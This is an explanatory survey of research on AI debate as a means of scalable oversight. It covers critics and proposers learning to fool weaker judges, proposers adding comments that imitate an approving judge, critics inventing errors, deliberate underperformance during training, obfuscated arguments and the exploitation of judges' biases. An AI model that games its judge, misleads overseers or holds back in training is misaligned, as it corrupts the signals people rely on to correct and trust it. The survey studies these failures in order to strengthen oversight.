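Arcadia Alignment gives an example of selection helping that is less reassuring than it first appears. A walker starts at the centre of a tree with several arms of equal length and keeps moving to a random neighbouring point. The program has to calculate the average number of steps needed to visit every point. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the sample in the problem statement. A weak critique tried several small cases without finding a failure, and the judge gave the program a 59 percent chance of being right.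 The judge's estimate dropped to zero after a stronger critique used the case of two arms with one point each, gave the true answer as 4 and pointed out that the formula produces 6.

The winning critique was right that the program was wrong, but its arithmetic was faulty, and the judge believed it. The correct answer is 5. The first step always reaches one of the two end points. Each attempt to reach the other then takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. The same kind of mistake could lead a judge to reject a correct program.

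The comparison also makes the unoptimized critic look stronger than it would with a single critique, because its score is averaged over up to 50 critiques, which cancels out many of the judge's errors. A follow-up comment on the post reported that averaging had a large effect, while selecting the harshest critique had little effect except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. The advantage may therefore come more from asking the judge about the same solution many times than from conflict between two players.

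Arcadia Alignment leaves open whether training a critic is worthwhile. The margins of error were too wide to rule out a small benefit, and the proposer may have been under too little optimization pressure to make a better critic necessary. Sampling also treats each question separately, whereas a model in training could learn a single trick that works on the judge across thousands of questions. A trained critic might be needed to expose it.

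### Better answers and worse verdicts

Reinforcement learning can produce such habits. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to play both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes this experiment as concurrent with its own. In the short version, the proposer wrote a solution, the critic responded and the judge decided. In the long version, the proposer could reply to the critic, and the critic then responded again before the judge decided.

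Wells and colleagues compared debate with two ways of training the proposer alone. One, a form of consultancy, used the judge's opinion of the solution as the reward. The other based the reward on whether the final answer matched the answer key. Answer accuracy rose in every run. As the researchers had predicted, consultancy did worst, the answer-key reward did best, and both versions of debate finished in between.

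When Wells and colleagues used the original Qwen model as the judge instead, the four methods gave similar results. That judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

In the long debates, the Llama judge's agreement with the answer key dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn solutions forcefully whether or not they contained a mistake. The Qwen judge also got worse, but more slowly and by less. Wells and colleagues blamed the debate rules, which rewarded the critic for every rejection and did not penalize dishonesty.

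Answer accuracy still kept rising, and the harsh judge in the invented example suggests why. Wells and colleagues had the model make eight attempts at each problem and subtracted the average reward from each attempt's reward. A judge who lowered every attempt's reward by the same amount would therefore not have changed what the proposer learned. Accuracy could keep rising as long as correct solutions still scored somewhat higher than incorrect ones.

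This stops working if the critic gets every solution rejected with the same score, because all eight advantages are then zero and the proposer learns nothing more. The same model also plays both roles, so training it to make unfounded accusations in half of its speeches could affect how honest it is outside the debate. Measuring the accuracy of its answers in mathematics wouldn't reveal this.

Wells and colleagues ran each version once, with a single random seed, so another run might rank the methods differently. They also put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for consultancy, and the prompts encouraged debaters to seek the truth, so the reward may not fully explain the results. They did not test a critic that stays fixed while the proposer trains, which Arcadia Alignment's results suggest might work just as well.

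Some of the improvement may have come from the Qwen model learning to fit familiar solutions into fewer tokens. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points out that the model could already solve most of these problems, and suggests that this is why Wells and colleagues limited its hidden reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. The same paper reports that debate reduced reward hacking in its own experiment, which used harder problems. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* still described the exploitation of judges as an open problem in October 2026.

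### When training starts from a bad habit

Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied in September 2026 how well debate training corrects a model that already performs badly on certain questions. In one setting, they trained only a critic, using simulated judges that varied in how reliably they penalized its failures. Accuracy recovered more slowly under weaker judges. In the other, they trained both debaters by self-play on multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy recovered more slowly when debates had more rounds, and the choice of judge made little difference.

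In the first experiment, the critic was still improving at the end even with a perfect judge, so judging errors did not cause all of the delay. In the second experiment, Brown and colleagues attributed most of the delay to poor transfer, meaning that what the debaters learned on ordinary questions hardly helped on the affected ones. Both experiments used small models with artificially created weaknesses, and naturally occurring ones may be easier or harder to remove.

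Longer debates had a different effect in Arcadia Alignment's experiments on code and grid puzzles, where an extra round improved the choice of answers. During training, debaters get a reward only after the last speech, so more speeches make it harder to tell which one led to the reward. A longer debate could therefore produce a better verdict but train a model more slowly.

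## Debate training and reward hacking in mathematics

In Wells and colleagues' experiment, a model's answers improved while its critic was learning to mislead the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a better outcome on harder problems. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer with a critic than without one, and the model's answers ended up slightly better. Both results depended on keeping the critiques short.

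### How a model learns to fool its judge

Early in RLAIF training, doing the task better is usually the easiest way to win the judge's approval, and exploiting the judge's mistakes tends to come later. Lambert explains in a lecture that optimizing an imperfect measure first improves the real objective and then makes it worse.

In an extreme example, Zhou (*More Convincing, Not More Correct*, 2026) trained Qwen3 models with suppressed reasoning on school mathematics problems and used a judge model's verdict as the reward. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, but only 20 percent of the answers were correct. A strict panel of three judges from different model families still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers.

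The Google DeepMind researchers expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the training of the next, so the judge will usually be weaker than the model it judges. They designed their experiment to imitate this.

### A stronger model and a frozen judge

The model in training belonged to the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed unchanged throughout training. The problems came from a private collection resembling the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The researchers trained on half the problems and kept the other half for validation. On its own, the judge solved 66.7 percent of the validation problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

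One model played both the proposer and the critic, with a different prompt for each role. The proposer wrote a solution that ended in a final answer, and the critic read the solution and wrote a short critique. The model could reason privately first in either role. The judge then decided whether the final answer was correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

The researchers sampled the judge's verdict eight times for each debate. The proposer's reward, *r*, was the share of those votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest:

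proposer's reward = *r*

critic's reward = 1 − *r*

If six of the eight votes favoured the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Averaging votes reduces the effect of the judge's random errors but does not correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

The baseline had no critic, so the judge saw only the solution. A third version, which served as an approximate ceiling, gave a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the true answer and 0 otherwise. In the other two versions, the researchers used the true answers only for measurement.

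### Measuring whether the verdicts track the truth

Judge accuracy can hide reward hacking, because a judge who approves everything still scores well when most solutions are correct. The researchers instead used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

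TP (true positives) is the number of correct solutions accepted, and TN (true negatives) is the number of incorrect solutions rejected. FP (false positives) is the number of incorrect solutions accepted, and FN (false negatives) is the number of correct solutions rejected.

In a hypothetical example, the proposer solves 70 of 100 problems both early and late in training but learns to sound more convincing.

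| Stage | TP | FN | FP | TN | Solutions accepted | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 63 | 7 | 9 | 21 | 72% | 84% | 0.61 |
| Late | 69 | 1 | 24 | 6 | 93% | 75% | 0.33 |

The judge accepts 21 more solutions, although no more of them are correct, and the MCC falls by almost half. The MCC would also fall if a critic persuaded the judge to reject correct solutions, so a drop can indicate hacking by either player.

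The researchers define reward hacking as a decline in the judge's MCC during training, but the MCC can also fall for other reasons. As a model improves, its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. The MCC also depends slightly on how many solutions are correct. If a judge always accepted 90 percent of correct solutions and rejected 70 percent of incorrect ones, its MCC would fall from 0.62 to 0.60 as answer accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent. A falling MCC is much stronger evidence of hacking if the reward keeps rising while answer accuracy falls.

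### A small gain and a lasting one

In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) declined steadily, and answer accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. With a critic, the reward rose less and the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Answer accuracy levelled off about 40 percent of the way through training and did not collapse afterwards.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak answer accuracy (validation) |
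|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.63% |
| Judge, with critic | 4 | 74.74% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.30% |

With the baseline's peak as the starting point and training on true answers as the ceiling, debate closed nearly half of the gap:

performance gap recovered = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45 percent

The researchers calculated a 99.87 percent probability that debate had the higher peak. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The estimate that debate recovered 45 percent of the gap is also uncertain, since the ceiling comes from a single run. If the ceiling were 75.85 percent, the lower end of that run's 95 percent interval, debate would have recovered about 66 percent of the gap.

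The researchers care more about the lasting accuracy than about the two extra points. Without true answers, a developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, and training for too long without a critic erases much of the model's gain. Comparing the peaks therefore overstates how well the baseline would do in practice, because the researchers needed the true answers to find its peak.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar late collapse in a model that evaluated its own solutions. Stopping training early could have avoided the collapse, but knowing when to stop would have required a way to measure accuracy. Supplying true answers for 1 percent of the prompts prevented it. If this works more widely, developers who can check a few answers may have a cheaper alternative to debate. The Google DeepMind comparison did not include this method.

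The proposer also learned much less per step in debate than in the baseline, and a slower learner might take longer to start hacking. To keep training with two players stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, to a quarter of its usual value, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower learning probably doesn't explain everything, because debate also reached a higher peak. When the researchers matched players from different stages of training against each other, both players seemed to have largely stopped improving by the time accuracy levelled off. But the three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so there was no baseline with the lower learning rate for comparison.

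### What the players learned

Without a critic, the proposer learned to add to its solutions comments that imitated the judge or an approving opponent. About 90 percent of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30 percent complete, and almost all did by the time it was 60 percent complete. The proposer also took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

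In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and by lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer noted that any combination of the first seven letters could still be in the pile, which gives 128 possibilities. It assumed that letter 9 would always come next.

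But letter 9 may have been typed before lunch, or may arrive after some of the others are done. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9: it can take any of *k* + 1 places in the order, or be finished already. Adding these up over all combinations of remaining letters gives 704. The judge repeated the proposer's argument, including the mistaken assumption, and accepted 128.

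In a debate about another problem, the critic helped the judge catch this kind of mistake. The proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression and gave a lower limit of about 15.86 as the answer. The critic objected that no permitted numbers reach that limit. The judge tried several ways to find the true minimum, about 15.97, and failed, but it confirmed the critic's objection and rejected the answer. The researchers chose this example to illustrate a good critique.

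Many critiques were less useful. Some pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, but others quibbled about the wording of the problem. These quibbles occasionally won a few votes but rarely a majority. Critics often conceded early in training but seldom later. Their instructions were to confirm correct solutions in one version of the prompt and to make the strongest case against the solution in another. After training, critics behaved the same under both, because the reward depended only on getting solutions rejected.

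Tricks that work on a judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. The gap in reward between training problems and new ones was much larger when the model trained on true answers than when it trained on the judge's verdicts. The difference between these two gaps grew when the model trained on only a fifth of the problems. The researchers suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many problems, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. A few tasks with an easily fooled judge could then teach a model habits that it uses on many other tasks.

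### A weaker judge and an extra speech

The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the proposer learned to fool this judge very quickly. Adding a critique slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and letting the proposer rebut the critique slowed it further. Answer accuracy also improved with a critique and improved again with a rebuttal, nearly matching the accuracy reached with the normal judge and a critique alone. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, a rebuttal gave no advantage.

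Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added little without training, but left open whether they would help during training. These results suggest that they can help if the judge is weak.

The transcripts are less encouraging because critics facing the weak judge mostly bluffed, for example by misquoting the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. When the proposer could reply, it became more forceful and accusatory, but the judge also paid more attention to the mathematics. Some of the rebuttal's benefit may therefore have come from undoing the critic's damage.

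The weak judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's, but with a rebuttal it declined about as fast as the normal judge's did with only a critique. The researchers suggest that answer accuracy may depend more on how fast a judge deteriorates than on how good it is at the start, although a worse judge also slows learning.

### Players told to mislead

In another test, the researchers instructed the proposer to hide a mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. Accuracy started much lower than with ordinary prompts but eventually reached a similar peak, both with and without a critic. The researchers think the proposer could win more easily by solving the problem correctly than by defending a false answer. With the weak judge and no critic, the proposer spent about 20 percent of training learning to ignore the instruction, and then learned to fool the judge.

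In another experiment with the weak judge, both players were told to mislead, which for the critic meant defending wrong answers and attacking right ones. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts were worse, but peak answer accuracy was about the same as with ordinary prompts.

The researchers call this a relatively mild test and leave the study of misbehaviour learned in training to later work. In a companion post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Zachary Kenton and their team add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try as hard as they can to win. Two already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge. The team plans to start with models that don't do this and keep rewarding them for opposing each other.

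### Simpler remedies and better-informed critics

Two simpler methods did worse than the baseline. In one, the judge compared two solutions and picked the one it preferred, in the hope that seeing a correct solution would expose a wrong one. The model learned to fool the judge even faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In the other, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell faster, perhaps because the model also had to work on the format.

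Debate also performed similarly to or worse than the baseline when draws were allowed or the critic stayed frozen while the proposer trained. The researchers conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment, however, had found that a fixed critic was about as useful as an optimized one for selecting among existing answers. The results may differ because only a proposer in training can learn a trick that gets past a fixed critic on many problems. The frozen-critic tests were preliminary, and the researchers gave no figures for them.

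To see why the critic in the main experiment stopped improving fairly early, the researchers also trained critics with the true answers, keeping the proposer's solutions fixed. Critics learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict.

So the critic could learn to recognize many errors, but had trouble getting the judge to use that information. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear training signal, or too unlikely to change its initial judgment. The task also differed from the critic's usual one because it required supporting correct solutions as well as attacking incorrect ones. Even so, the slow progress suggests that improving the critic alone might not close the remaining gap with training on true answers.

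### The limit on critiques

The main caveat to the positive result is that it was obtained with a word limit on critiques and rebuttals. The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won almost every debate. Answer accuracy then collapsed, according to the companion post.

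One reason is that the judge favoured longer critiques, as the model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment favoured longer arguments. The format also gives an advantage to the critic, which reads the solution before deciding how to attack it, whereas the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack. Even with the limit, critics relied on emphatic formatting and exaggerated claims, as well as pointing out real mistakes.

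Adding a critic made the judge less likely to believe the proposer when the proposer was wrong, but the critic then exploited the judge instead. The researchers think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

The three limits on critique length gave similar accuracy, so the result doesn't depend on one carefully chosen limit. But with 150 words, critics became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, and the researchers did not establish how much longer critiques could get before training failed. A short limit, however, may not leave the critic enough room to explain a subtle mistake.

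Limiting length may not be enough on other tasks. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model trained on the verdicts of a small judge learned to write very long replies. Adding a reward based on length led to other exploits. All of these exploits worked less well on a much stronger judge, which fits the Google DeepMind researchers' suggestion that longer critiques might be safe with a strong enough judge.

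A developer who didn't have the correct answers would still notice if the critic won nearly every debate. They would have more trouble detecting a limit that was slightly too generous, or one so strict that the judge missed real errors.

The researchers attribute the difference between their results and those of Wells and colleagues mainly to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues' model had little left to learn except how to persuade, while the Gemini model still had to learn to solve its problems and criticize solutions. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also used different models and rules, and the word limit may account for some of the difference.

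### Whether only the first answer matters

Developers would keep only the proposer's first answer, so the companion post argues that what the critic says mostly doesn't matter, as long as the proposer ends up giving correct and well-behaved answers. The critic may even lie, like a lawyer arguing a case regardless of the facts. An aggressive critic forces the proposer to write solutions that are very hard to attack.

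The test in which both players were told to mislead gives this view some support. The proposer still learned to solve the problems, presumably because correct solutions continued to earn more reward than incorrect ones, as in Wells and colleagues' experiment.

This breaks down in the runs without a word limit, where the critic's behaviour also ruined the proposer's answers. The researchers also suspect that debate reached a higher peak because the judge stayed reliable, so the proposer kept learning mathematics instead of persuasion. If so, the critic's honesty matters at least indirectly.

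As in Wells and colleagues' experiment, the model could also carry over habits from its role as critic. The companion post warns that a coding model rewarded for tampering with its tests might come to believe more generally that the ends justify the means. Rewarding a critic for false accusations could have a similar effect. The researchers acknowledge that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning, but using separate models would take twice as much memory. They did not measure whether debate training changed the model's honesty in other situations.

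The accuracy figures also don't measure how the proposer reached its answers. Late in debate training, the proposer still relied on shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

### Tasks without an answer key

The researchers chose mathematics so that they could measure reward hacking, but they want to use debate on tasks that have no answers to train on. Their examples include summaries of very long documents, open-ended research and decisions that involve conflicting values. Even in programming, tests don't cover everything that matters, such as whether other people can maintain the code.

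They say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks without a fixed answer. They see reason for doubt because a mathematical argument eventually has to agree with such an answer. Without one, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that is merely plausible or flattering.

Mathematics may have been the harder test in one respect. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with flawed reasoning can still reach the right answer. Even after a critic found a flaw, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself. If a task called for sound reasoning instead of a particular answer, a critic could win by showing the judge a serious flaw.

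To study tasks without an answer key, the companion post suggests training with smaller models and treating the verdicts of a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as ground truth. Liu and colleagues' models learned to fool a judge of this kind, so people would still have to read some of the answers.

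## From better verdicts to scalable oversight

Researchers in Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment could check every verdict against a known answer. Debate is meant for systems whose answers nobody can check that way, so higher accuracy on tasks with known answers is only part of the case for relying on it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) tried to set out the whole case in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Developers use a safety case to explain, with evidence, why they believe a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one is a sketch because it relies on research that still had to be done, and Buhl and colleagues did not think the argument was strong with the techniques available then.

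### What the argument needs

In Buhl and colleagues' scenario, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model for its own AI research. One copy of the model advises the staff but can't run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, spends perhaps 12 hours on work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. It trains the model by debate to keep it from sabotaging the research, for example by reporting false results. Buhl and colleagues leave out questions that involve value judgements, so their argument would not cover those even if it were complete.

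The argument rests on four claims.

| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as possible | A proof that models with realistic computing power can play well, signs that training has levelled off, and evidence that the model isn't holding back |
| A model that plays well gives mostly correct answers | A proof that a short debate reaches the same result as a far longer examination, and trials of human judges |
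| The model stays about as accurate in use | Evidence that debate training continues during use and is set up correctly |
| The remaining errors can't add up to serious harm | An analysis of how the model could do harm, and an estimate of how many bad actions it could take |

Experiments on judge accuracy address only part of the second claim. In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues wrote that debate had helped when the debaters had more information than the judge, but not when they had little or no advantage. The later gains on code, logic puzzles and mathematics make that assessment look too pessimistic. Buhl and colleagues also noted that most experiments had used the QuALITY stories, in debates that did little to break a question into smaller ones. This is a serious gap because the theory behind debate depends on breaking questions down.

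### How a short debate can settle a long question

The theory comes from computational complexity, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that has limited time. Alone, the program can answer only questions that are quick to solve. With one adviser who supplies an answer and evidence for it, it can also answer questions whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. With two opponents who take turns and play perfectly, it can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains the questions a computer could answer with limited memory, even if the calculation took an extremely long time.

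One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half. She correctly gives four for 1 to 8, so she must claim three for 9 to 16, where there are only two. Bob points to that half. Alice splits it into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob points to the second part. After two more splits, Alice is left claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge has to check only that number. Doubling the range adds one step, so about 100 steps would settle a count over 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, far too many to check one by one.

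Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but can count the score at the end. If both players are strong, one game is evidence about all the other games they could have played from the same position.

But Bob has to know which half contains the lie. With 16 numbers he can count the primes himself, but with 2¹⁰⁰ he would need an enormous amount of computing power. The 2018 result assumes both debaters have it. Irving and colleagues called these arguments "analogies only" and did not expect real models to reach the theoretical limit.

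Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. They proved that an honest debater can win with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements needed also stays the same however long the argument is. For example, if a model drafted a legal contract, people would have to read only a few sentences to give feedback on all of it. The proofs also cover human judgements that vary at random.

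In return, a debater must write out a full argument that people could check in principle, although they will check only a tiny part. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works. The 2023 paper relies on competition because the classic methods for checking a single untrusted adviser fail when some steps depend on human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless develops proofs of this kind with only one adviser, so competition may not always be necessary.

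### A flaw that neither debater can find

Debaters can avoid writing out everything by breaking a claim into parts and examining only the disputed one, as Alice and Bob did with the primes. But a dishonest debater can then use an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither side can find. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it appeared in experiments with human debaters.

Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. If it weren't, some number from 2 to 92 would divide it, so she splits that range into ten parts and claims, for each part, that it contains no divisor. One of her ten claims is false, because 8,633 is 89 × 97. Bob can easily find 89 and win.

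Now suppose the number is the product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long. Both debaters can use a quick calculation called the Miller–Rabin test to learn that the number isn't prime, but not to find its divisors. No known method finds them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, which is why some encryption systems use such numbers. Bob knows that one of Alice's ten claims is false, but not which one. If he guesses and Alice splits that part into ten again, he has a one in ten chance of choosing correctly each time. After six rounds, the chance that he has guessed correctly every time is one in a million.

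No simple rule for the judge solves this. If Bob loses whenever he can't find the flaw, dishonest debaters will learn to hide their flaws this way. If Alice loses whenever her argument is too long to check, an honest debater with a long, correct argument will lose too. In this example Bob could show the judge the result of the quick test, but on many questions a debater may have good reason to suspect an error but be unable to prove it that way.

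### Estimates in place of attacks

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part where she thinks his estimate is too high or too low, says which, and breaks that part down further. At the end, a person judges a part that is small enough to check.

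In the example with the huge number, Bob says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a divisor and that each is equally likely to be the one. He therefore gives each of Alice's ten claims a 90 percent chance of being true. Suppose, for simplicity, that the debate lasts one round and the truth about the part she picks then comes out. If she says that Bob's estimate was too low, she receives:

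reward = outcome − Bob's estimate

The outcome is 1 if the part is true and 0 if it is false. If she says the estimate was too high, the sign is reversed. Since Alice can't locate the divisor either, she can only pick a part at random. By saying that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once:

average reward = 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice could profit by finding the divisor, but that would disprove her original claim. She also receives a reward at the start if her answer fits Bob's estimate for the whole question. Bob has run the quick test and gives "prime" a very low probability, so that answer earns her almost nothing.

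Bob can't dismiss everything Alice says. He loses reward if she shows that his estimates for the parts don't fit his estimate for the whole, or if his last estimate disagrees with the human judge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a suitable Bob can stop a dishonest Alice from profiting on average. An honest Alice can also win, provided that she knows the answer to every part she raises and that her argument is stable. In a stable argument, small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, then:

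probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

The smaller ρ is, the more stable the argument. If 8 out of 12 studies find a drug effective, two of the eight would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. If exactly two of the eight, picked at random, are wrong, each has a one in four chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten indispensable steps is less stable. Its ρ is 10, because a one in ten chance of error at each step can be enough to guarantee that one step is wrong.

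When Alice has only an unstable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. That is safer than accepting false claims, but it could make the protocol useless for some questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove mathematical claims in a form a computer can check, and reserving this kind of debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. By this reasoning, debate may suit a review of noisy medical studies better than a delicate proof, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that debate works best on whatever is easiest to verify.

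Stability also affects how many debates training needs. With five rounds of ten parts each, an opponent who guesses would find the flaw in about one debate in 100,000. If ρ is 4, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 4⁵ (about 1,000) debates to produce a useful training signal.

The proof leaves practical problems. The limit it places on Bob's effort includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of parts per round. This factor is 64 with two parts and more than a billion with ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him requires the true answers, so in practice training would have to find him another way. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability wrongly. Three of its authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the new definition.

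### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train a prover and an estimator on questions about the QuALITY stories. Both players started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and later runs used versions with 3 and 8 billion. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match this judge's verdicts on individual claims, and used reinforcement learning to reward the prover for exposing bad estimates and reaching correct answers.

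Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60 percent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it barely changed from its starting model. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the parts of the argument had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave each one a probability of around 50 percent, even though it could read the story.

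Guan and Hou matched these failures to the assumptions in the theory. The estimates were unreliable, the arguments were incoherent and therefore unstable, the prover did not learn to respond to the estimator's mistakes, and the judge's verdicts were noisy. They blame a structural mismatch between the rewards and what this kind of training can learn, and say that scale was not the main cause. But they also list small models and shallow debates among the likely reasons. They don't think the result refutes prover-estimator debate.

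The size of the models seems the more likely explanation. Because the prover hardly changed during training, the experiment can't show what a prover would do after learning to win. It also included no deliberately hidden flaws, so it didn't test whether the new rules deal with obfuscated arguments. It does show that training may not find the strategies the theory assumes, even when the rules create good incentives in theory.

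### Whether the model is holding back

A model might also underperform on purpose. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Its rewards would level off, and training would look complete.

The levelling off in the mathematics experiment is the kind of evidence Buhl and colleagues want for the claim that training has settled. It doesn't show that the players had found the best strategies or that they weren't holding back.

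Buhl and colleagues wrote that the lack of a guarantee against exploration hacking is a major gap. One of their ideas is to freeze the prover and keep training its opponent. If the prover's reward doesn't drop much, they would count this as evidence that it had been playing its best. Another is to draw many arguments from a trusted model and pick the best, which sets a minimum standard the trained model should be able to meet. They also suggest training models to hold back on purpose and checking whether the tests above can detect this.

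### Judges with predictable weaknesses

Even if both debaters play perfectly, the result depends on the person who judges the last step. That person's random mistakes should average out over many debates, but systematic mistakes don't, because training rewards debaters for exploiting them.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured one kind of systematic error. They had language models argue over who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions, then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. Some versions added professional-sounding jargon or an extra supporting reason, some contained logical fallacies, and others exploited people's tendency to stick to the first thing they hear. The facts of each case stayed the same, and the altered side accused the real culprit in half of the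 versions and an innocent suspect in the other half.

Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect. The changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 2.9 to 14.2. If two sides were otherwise equally convincing, the side with the altered speeches would win about 59 percent of the time. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own because few people saw each one.

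The experiment doesn't show how much such rhetoric would distort an ordinary debate. The researchers kept an altered debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges and moved none of them the other way, so these examples were unusually effective. They also altered only one side. In training, both debaters would have reason to use these techniques, and the effects might cancel out. Judges would become less accurate if the techniques helped liars more than honest debaters, or if they displaced useful evidence. Still, the opponent's replies were not enough to protect the judges, and training with a biased judge would teach both debaters to use jargon and bad logic.

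Breaking a question into parts creates another weakness, because a debater could use a word in one sense in one part of an argument and in a different sense in another. A judge who saw only one part would find nothing wrong. Buhl and colleagues note that prover-estimator debate does not prevent this trick, although some other versions of debate do by letting a debater cross-examine the opponent.

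A model would usually have to imitate the judges for them to work at the scale of training. The imitation would also have to be free of systematic errors of its own, and the experiments on prior beliefs showed that some models imitate people badly.

### When the gap between debater and judge grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the model being overseen. They measured general ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They also rated models separately as debaters and as judges, using 20 questions from each of four datasets.

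On three of the datasets, more generally capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge as debaters. On the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions, neither skill changed much with general ability. Engels and colleagues find this encouraging because it suggests that a good judge may remain effective even against very persuasive debaters.

From these trends, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the stronger system were 400 points above the first overseer. At that gap, people would be expected to prefer the stronger system's answers about 91 percent of the time. The estimate for debate was 51.7 percent, and success became less likely as the gap grew. The estimates for three other tests (finding a hidden liar, detecting sabotaged code and preventing a simulated escape) were between 9 and 14 percent. Elasky and colleagues cite debate's rate as the highest of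 the four. However, a judge who tossed a coin would be right in half of the debates, while random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's higher rate is very weak evidence of how well it works.

The 400-point estimate is also an extrapolation. The models in the study had ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so the largest gap was 274 points. All of them are much less capable than the models of 2026, and they were prompted rather than trained to deceive.

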